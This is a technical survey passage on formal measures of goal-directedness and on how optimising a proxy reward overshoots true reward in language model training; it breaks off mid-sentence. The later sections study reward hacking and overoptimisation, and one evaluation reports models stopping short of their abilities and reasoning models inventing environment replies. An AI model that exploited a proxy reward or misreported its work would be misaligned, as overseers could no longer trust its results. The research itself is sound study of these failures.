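Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that behaviour alone can't justify ascribing a utility function to a system. Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Her definition of *goal-directed intelligence* compares the complexity of a policy with the complexity of the goal meant to explain it.

A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and a prior $\zeta$ (the agent's initial beliefs about its environment) such that every policy $\pi'$ with at least as much expected utility under $\zeta$ satisfies

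$$K(\pi')\;\ge\;K(U)+D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+g.$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, and $\zeta_0$ is a universal prior that favours simple environments. The divergence $D$ stands for the complexity of the agent's beliefs. In other words, any policy that does as well must be at least $g$ bits more complex than the goal and the prior together.

Suppose a goal takes 1,000 bits to describe, the prior takes 500, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 5,000. Then $g$ is 3,500. If we instead explain the same behaviour by a reward for following exactly that policy, the reward's description has to contain the policy, so it also takes about 5,000 bits and $g$ is about zero. The definition uses the goal and prior that give the highest $g$, so a contrived reward doesn't lower the score of a policy that has a better explanation.

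One reader objected that any way of compressing the reward would also compress the policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy answered that this is true only of the contrived reward. A policy can be much more complex than some other reward that explains it, and only such policies are intelligent under the definition.

Perfect chess has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can search every line of play. One version of Kosoy's measure therefore also counts computing time and memory. It takes the logarithm of the time, so that searching through all strings of $n$ bits adds about as much complexity as writing down $n$ bits. A program that plays well and quickly can then be far more complex than the rules of chess. Kosoy first thought the definition had to account for computing resources, but later concluded that it also works without doing so,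 because no program can compute the universal prior exactly.

If the goal and prior are fixed, their complexities are constants, and $g$ is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes. The baseline favours simple policies in the same way as the random programs that Kosoy suggested for Levin's score. Suppose only three policies do as well as the agent's, with complexities of 20, 22 and 22 bits. The chance of drawing one of them is $2^{-20}+2\times2^{-22}$, which is 19.4 bits on Yudkowsky's scale, close to the simplest policy's complexity of 20 bits.

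Kosoy also conjectures that chance is unlikely to produce goal-directed intelligence, and that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals. The second conjecture means that if two combinations of goal and prior both explain an agent's policy, the best policy for one is nearly the best for the other. Kosoy later said that her formal statement of this conjecture was probably false, though another version might work. Even a true version wouldn't identify a single utility function, because two utility functions can have the same best policy.

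The first conjecture fails for the formula above, because the divergence penalises contrived *beliefs* too little. Suppose a policy presses left or right 1,000 times, following a table of coin flips, and the utility is the fraction of presses that turn on a light. The prior gives a probability of 1023/1024 to a world where the light comes on only as long as every press so far has matched the table, and the other 1/1024 goes to the universal prior. Even a mismatch on the last press lowers expected utility by 0.000999, which is more than the 0.000977 that the universal prior can add back. Any policy that does as well must therefore contain the whole table, which takes about 1,000 bits. But the divergence is at most $\log_2 1024$, or 10 bits, and the utility function is short, so a policy that follows almost any table of coin flips gets a high score. Replacing the divergence with the length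 of the shortest program for the prior would fix this example, because that program would also have to contain the table.

Kosoy has since developed another measure of agency. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that the new measure may give low scores to some very agentic programs, because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple, but stresses that this argument is not a proof.

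### Agents and devices

An observer can ask whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanism alone, instead of looking for a goal that makes the behaviour optimal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called these two ways of explaining a system the intentional stance and the physical stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate which one to choose.

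Some of Dennett's examples illustrate this. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are more useful. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but its mechanism is a huge list of numbers, so it is much easier to say that the network wants to win.

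The observer starts with a probability of one half that the system is a device, which maps inputs to outputs, and one half that it is an agent, which mostly picks the best action for some goal. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture of many specific devices or agents. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the probabilities that the two mixtures give to the observed behaviour, then by Bayes' theorem

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}.$$

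Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each mixture's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Odds |
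|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for device |

On the third path, the triangle takes nearly twice as long as necessary but still counts as an agent, because the balloon is so hard to reach that a device would be even less likely to get there.

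In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the observer allowed agents to switch goals, the agent mixture scored 30.3 against 64.5 for the device, and since a lower score means a better fit, the triangle looked like an agent. Without goal switching, the agent mixture scored 92.1 and the triangle looked like a device. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends on which goals the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept this by calling their definition relative.

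Orseau and colleagues avoid contrived rewards in these tests by allowing only four goals. Their general proposal allows any computable reward function and halves its weight for each extra bit of length. This scheme doesn't penalise agents for the computation needed to find their best actions. If the observer penalises devices for computing time, everything may therefore look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of reward functions. This may work, but they don't derive the factor of two.

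*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with having certain beliefs and acting optimally on them towards a goal, rather than comparing predictions. This makes the definition exact, but any system would seem to pass the test if its reward were constant, so we would still need a way to exclude trivial goals.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

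*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is also based on prediction, but it gives a number for each goal instead of classifying the system as an agent or a device. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it optimises that function.

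Their main example is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right, with equal chance, and moves one way or the other. To predict what a mouse that wants cheese will do, we need to allow for mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that the mouse could attain, and for each level take the *most random* policy that attains it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. For a single decision, these policies have the form

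$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}},$$

where $s$ is the situation, $d$ is the action, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the policy chooses better actions. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it always chooses the best action. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the mouse than random choice among $n$ actions does:

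$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\ln\tfrac1n\right].$$

For a sequence of decisions, the terms are added up, and $\pi_\beta$ takes later rewards into account.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best prediction is a policy that also goes towards it 80% of the time, which requires $\beta=\ln 2$. Its average log-probability is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2$, or −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. Scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and 0.69 nats is 1 bit.

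Multiplying the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the score. If the utilities double, the best $\beta$ halves and the predictions stay the same. If $\beta$ were fixed, rescaling the utilities would change the score. At $\beta=1$, for example, doubling them raises the average log-probability for the mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem to want the cheese more.

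The score also stays the same if we multiply the utilities by a *negative* number, because $\beta$ can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than random.

To calculate the score for a known utility function, a program starts with some $\beta$, works out $\pi_\beta$ backwards from the last decision, and compares its expected utility with the real policy's. It raises $\beta$ if the real policy does better and lowers it if the real policy does worse. The 80% mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, so a program that starts from $\beta=0$ raises $\beta$ until the expected utility of $\pi_\beta$ is also 0.6. If the utility function is unknown, the program adjusts that as well, for example by representing it with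 a neural network. It may then miss the best explanation, so the resulting score is only a lower bound.

### Pursuing a goal and achieving it

MEG can be high for an agent that rarely succeeds and zero for one that always does. The table compares five mice.

| Mouse | Gets the cheese | MEG for cheese (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, with cheese on both sides | 100% | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 |
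| Always goes towards the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always goes towards it, but a cat usually takes it first | 10% | 0.69 |
| Always runs away from it | 0% | 0.69, or −0.69 with a sign |

The first mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. All its actions have the same expected utility, so every $\pi_\beta$ is random and doesn't help predict what the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal that it can't influence. The fourth mouse nearly always fails, but going towards the cheese is still its best chance, and $\pi_\beta$ with a high $\beta$ predicts its behaviour perfectly.

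However, the measure separates pursuit from achievement only across environments. Within one environment, and for one utility function, MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility. For a single decision, $\ln\pi_\beta$ is $\beta$ times the action's expected utility minus a term that doesn't depend on the action, so the average of $\ln\pi_\beta$ under the real policy is $\beta$ times that policy's expected utility minus a constant. The same argument applies at each step of longer tasks. MEG therefore ranks all policies that do at least as well as random in the same order as expected reward. For a single decision, MEG equals the reversed divergence from the section on expected utility, with random action as the baseline, except that MEG drops the sign.

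MacDermott and colleagues run their experiments in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy, but with some of its moves replaced by random ones. It scored 2.4 for the true reward with 10% random moves and 0.20 with 50%. When the program could choose any utility function over squares, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9 respectively. The scores for the true reward are so low because they depend on the average reward, which a few falls from the cliff can greatly reduce.

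In the other experiment, the agent followed the best policy, but the goal covered between one and four squares.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an inferred utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. This explains most of the fall in the second column, though the score rises slightly at four squares. The third column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal, so a utility function that rewards only the squares in that part predicts its path better than the true reward does. In the first row, the inferred utility function does worse than the true reward, so the program must have missed a better explanation.

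The third column also shows a risk in inferring goals from behaviour. The agent was optimal for a reward that covered four squares, but the utility function that best predicts its behaviour covers fewer. This narrower goal describes well what the agent does in this grid, but it could predict poorly what the agent would do if someone blocked the nearest squares.

MEG deals with contrived rewards by limiting what the utility function may depend on. If the function may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be pointless. The observer has to choose other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the observer overlooks the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence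 of goal-directedness, but don't treat a low one as evidence that a system has no goals.

They also prove that if an agent's actions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the target. An observer can therefore detect a goal for next week without waiting until then, because the agent must already appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's result. But the score can't show whether tomorrow's result is the agent's final goal or only a means to a later one.

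### Tests on language models

Poor results may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

$$GD=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c^*]-\mathbb{E}[R_0]},$$

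where $R_\pi$ is the model's return, $R_0$ is the return from random actions, and $R_c^*$ is the best return possible for something with the model's level of ability. A score of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model gets three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.4 cm but averages only 16.8 cm. It gains 1.8 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.4 cm, so it scores 0.75. A second model that measures only well enough to average 16.2 cm, and reaches that average, scores 1 even though its towers are shorter.

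To estimate a model's ability, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices by a builder that makes errors of the same size but always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third was to build those towers as well, while 20% of actions failed at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. The last task combined all of these. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and number of blocks.

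Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when they also had to decide what to build, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

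The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar, with some exceptions, when Everitt and colleagues tested how willing the models were to rebuild a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed. Long conversations don't fully explain the shortfall either, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

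The method assumes that models put more effort into small tasks than large ones. A model that puts equally little effort into both would seem less able than it is, so its score would be too high. The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that other goal very well. The models tested date from early 2025, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies.

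An agent may also fail because it has a mistaken picture of the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to find its way to a goal square on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide, with the whole map in its prompt. It made the optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't just relying on habits such as moving right.

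The model was less reliable when there was a distraction. If a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suspect the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. A measure based only on the goal in the prompt would count these moves as errors, though they might be evidence of a second goal.

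Arghal and colleagues then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real map, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map.

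The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real map better than the reconstructed one. Two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a map with arbitrary errors would make some mistakes look sensible. The 57.9% needs to be compared with the results for such maps. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. The model contains information about the map, but it isn't clear that it uses this information in the places where the small network found it.

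### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are technical. If there is no cheese in the maze, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves optimally. So does a stone that can't move, and so does a mouse near a black hole that will end up in the hole whichever way it goes. These are good objections to treating all optimal behaviour as goal-directed, but not to MEG, which is zero in all three cases because the actions make no difference to utility. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this, but reply that zero is then the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed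 towards the missing cheese. That is true, but it isn't a problem for MEG, since the behaviour provides no evidence either way.

A more serious problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. An experimenter can separate some of these, for example by offering yellow plastic or feeding the mouse first, but each experiment leaves other possibilities open, such as that the mouse wants cheese only on weekdays. This limits what behaviour can reveal, but there may still be a fact about what the mouse would do, since scientific theories in general also go beyond the data.

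Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the cheese. If one sees the other move away, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, so neither mouse's behaviour makes sense without the other's. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes goal-directedness harder to calculate but doesn't make it subjective, just as the exact best move in chess is too hard to calculate but doesn't depend on the observer.

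Attempts to find a goal by looking inside the system, which might avoid relying on the observer's choices, have had mixed results. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the experiment tested only a few kinds of program, and only on raw weights. Arghal and colleagues examined a network's activity while it was working and did find information about the goal's location.

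Many researchers, including MacDermott and colleagues, follow Dennett in holding that we may attribute a goal to an agent when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we can't also claim that a measure based on prediction detects a goal the agent really has, because several different goals may each predict its behaviour well.

The score is therefore relative, but MEG has a single value once observers agree on the actions, the variables and the permitted utility functions. Similarly, a train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but everyone who measures from the platform should get the same answer. Abel and colleagues take this view of agency in general, with a frame of reference that includes a boundary around the agent and a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

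*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes examining how the system processes information instead, and argues that only systems capable of the highest of three classes of processing can have agency. But we would still have to choose the boundary between the system and its surroundings, which is part of choosing a frame.

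The comparison with speed is imperfect, though, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for goal-directedness. In CliffWorld, the same policy scored 18.9 for the true reward and 35.4 for an inferred utility function, and neither number can be calculated from the other. Abel and colleagues leave to future research how to define a frame mathematically and how to choose one.

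Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather study agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence without first specifying a goal. That avoids some of the problems with contrived rewards, but someone still has to decide what counts as persistence. For example, a mouse that keeps returning to the same corner may be persistently seeking something there, or it may just be stuck.

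## How strongly training optimises a reward

The measures so far apply to a finished agent. Training can optimise the same reward weakly or strongly, and so produce very different agents. If two Tetris programs train on the same reward function, one for an hour and the other for a month, the second will probably have changed much more since the start of training.

Researchers who train language models usually measure this movement by the KL divergence $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ of the new policy $\pi$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$, which takes the place of the baseline distribution.

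### Best-of-N selection

The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from the starting policy, scores each with the reward and keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model.

In the three-outcome example, suppose an agent takes the better of two draws from the baseline. It ends up with the worst outcome only if both draws produce it, which has probability 1/9. Both draws are worth 3 or less with probability 4/9, so the outcome worth 3 has probability 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9, which leaves 5/9 for the best outcome. Expected utility rises from 2.33 to 3.22, and the divergence from the baseline is

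$$\tfrac19\log_2\tfrac{1/9}{1/3}+\tfrac39\log_2\tfrac{3/9}{1/3}+\tfrac59\log_2\tfrac{5/9}{1/3}\approx0.233\text{ bits}.$$

Many papers use a general formula instead, $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, which is in nats. For $N=2$ it gives 0.193 nats, or 0.279 bits, which is too high here. The formula is exact when rewards vary continuously and never tie. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that a given response beats. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and for the best of N draws it has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The average of $\ln u$ for the best draw is $-1/N$, so the divergence is

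$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)\right]=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence when the list of responses is finite. In their example with two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however large $N$ is, while the formula grows without limit. In the three-outcome example with $N=100$, the true divergence is 1.585 bits and the formula gives 5.22.

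The formula's error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$ nats, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats at $N=1{,}000$. Probabilities that low are realistic for long pieces of text, but not for answers of "yes" or "no".

### A penalty for moving away

Training can also control how far the policy moves by charging for the distance. The policy then maximises

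$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-w\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $w$ is the penalty weight and the divergence is in nats. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_w(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/w}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x)=w\ln\frac{\pi_w(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+w\ln Z$. If we substitute this for the reward in $J$, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel, leaving

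$$J(\pi)=w\ln Z-w\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi_w$ is the unique best policy. It is the exponential optimiser that Cross and colleagues use as an example, with $k=1/w$. When $w$ is very large, $\pi_w$ stays close to the starting policy, and as $w$ approaches zero, it concentrates on the best outcome.

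| Policy | KL divergence from baseline (bits) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 2.33 |
| Penalty weight 4 | 0.105 | 2.95 |
| Penalty weight 2 | 0.309 | 3.34 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 0.655 | 3.68 |
| Penalty weight 0.5 | 1.054 | 3.88 |
| Best of 2 | 0.233 | 3.22 |
| Best of 4 | 0.801 | 3.77 |
| Best of 10 | 1.459 | 3.98 |
| Sure action | 1.585 | 3 |
| Gamble | 0.585 | 2 |

If we plot each policy's expected utility against the optimisation applied, measured as divergence, the penalised policies form the upper edge, because no other policy gets more expected utility from the same divergence. Best-of-N comes close to this edge: at 0.233 bits, the best of two draws reaches 3.222, and the most any policy can reach is 3.225.

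The sure action gains far less expected utility than its divergence of 1.585 bits allows. A penalised policy reaches the same expected utility with 0.123 bits, the figure that Garrabrant's least-disturbance measure gives with the divergence reversed. So divergence limits how much reward a policy can gain, but a large divergence doesn't mean that the policy gained any.

The strength that a given penalty weight represents depends on the units of reward, but the divergence doesn't.

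### When the reward is a proxy

Further optimisation is always an improvement if the reward is exactly what people want, but it can be harmful if the reward is only a proxy for that.

Suppose that one baseline draw in 1,000 is a fake, which is worth 0 but looks so impressive that the proxy ranks it above everything else. The fakes are part of the worst outcome's one-third share, so the baseline's expected utility is still 2.33. The proxy ranks all the other draws correctly. If an agent uses this proxy to pick the best of N draws, its true expected utility is:

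| N | 1 | 2 | 11 | 100 | 539 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected utility | 2.33 | 3.22 | 3.94 | 3.62 | 2.33 | 1.47 |

At first, selection mostly removes bad draws. After $N=11$, the growing chance of finding a fake outweighs this benefit, and from $N=539$ the agent does worse than it would without selection. The expected proxy reward rises throughout.

Some mistakes do less harm. If the proxy only swaps the outcomes worth 3 and 4, true utility peaks at 3.15 and then falls towards 3, which is still well above the baseline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy does no harm if it is too high by the same amount everywhere, because it still ranks everything correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

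### The experiment by Gao and colleagues

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then optimise a language model against its scores. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score at every stage.

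The gold score rose and then fell, both under best-of-N and under reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a'-b'\ln d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and the constants depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that value, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $N=60{,}000$. The second is probably wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

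Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation or over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, although it predicted the gold score well within a single method. Some changes to a policy that are unrelated to the reward also add to the divergence, as the sure action's wasted movement does.

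The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as the theory predicts, but it did not raise the gold score. Its effect was like stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain why the gold score falls. If the true reward and the error are independent and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the true reward still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy reward. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses that are unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when the answers are already too long. The experiment doesn't include the error that arises when people's judgements don't reflect what they want, because the gold model's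 labels are correct by definition.

### Later results

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from these results which formula is right.

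Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-N and similar methods, true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

The theorem is too broad because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose a proxy sorts responses into four classes, from the lowest proxy score to the highest, with baseline probabilities of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% and true values of 0, 4, 0 and 4. As $N$ increases, the average true value rises to 2.92 at $N=26$, falls to 1.21 at about $N=255$ and then climbs towards 4. For best-of-N, the theorem's conclusion does hold if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing $N$ relies on a single turning point, so without this condition it could settle on the wrong one.

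Other researchers have changed the selection rule to avoid the fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as N grew under ordinary best-of-N, but kept improving under a version that discounts high scores for unfamiliar answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another rule whose performance doesn't fall as N grows. The rule's ideal policy draws at random from the starting policy's responses above a cut-off score, which makes it a quantiliser.

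Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a policy should move from its starting point, given the amount of data used to train the proxy, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of its starting point can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which explains the square root in Gao's curves. They also prove that $M$ comparisons allow a gain of at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$. Moving further than about $\ln M$ nats therefore brings little or no extra gain, and doubling the useful distance requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

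To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, without noise in the labels, the predicted $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. But plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so this result barely distinguishes the two. Results for the larger proxies supported the prediction more clearly. The researchers also used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer with only a proxy can't do.

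The theorem proved by Aouad and colleagues implies that true reward levels off, rather than falls, with further optimisation. The proxy they construct is the best possible estimate of true reward from the comparisons, so its expected score equals the expected true reward, and further optimisation never lowers either. They warn that moving further than the data supports risks over-optimisation, but true reward would fall only if the proxy were a worse estimate than the data allows, as real reward models presumably are.

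### Proxies that fail in the limit

Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser that fits their definition, the expected true value falls to the lowest possible level as optimising power grows without limit. They then ask whether such a proxy could pass an accuracy test.

In the finite model, values range from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable), and the test limits the fraction of states on which the proxy may be wrong. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass a test that allows even one mistake. For example, if people rate our three outcomes at 0, 0.6 and 0.8, a proxy that rates the worst outcome at 1 and the others correctly is wrong about only one state, but an optimiser will end up in that state.

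The test is easier to satisfy safely when some states have a perfect rating of 1. If the ratings are 0, 0.75 and 1, a single mistake can at most create a tie with the best outcome. A catastrophic proxy has to get two states wrong, rating the best outcome below 1 and the worst outcome above all the others.

In a continuous world, no such test is strict enough, because however rare and small the permitted errors, some proxy passes but has a narrow spike of high value at the worst state. A third model assumes that the proxy increases with everything people care about, but may trade those things off differently. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Such a proxy can lead only to states where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If people find all those states acceptable, no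 such proxy is catastrophic.

The proofs support these conclusions, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The theorem also concerns unlimited optimisation. Suppose the spike has a baseline probability of $2^{-100}$. A policy that lands there with probability $P$ must diverge from the baseline by at least $100P-1$ bits, so a policy within 10 bits of the baseline lands there at most 11% of the time, even if it aims for nothing else. Best-of-N with $N=1{,}000$ would almost never find it. The danger the theorem identifies is therefore a reason to limit optimisation.

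### A useful middle range

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and argue that a highly capable agent with a fixed proxy will tend to cause a catastrophe. They compare ignorance of the world with ignorance of the true reward. An untrained robot that knows nothing about its surroundings will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something worthless. They define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below some threshold $v$, which lies between the expected true rewards of these two robots.

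Their first theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

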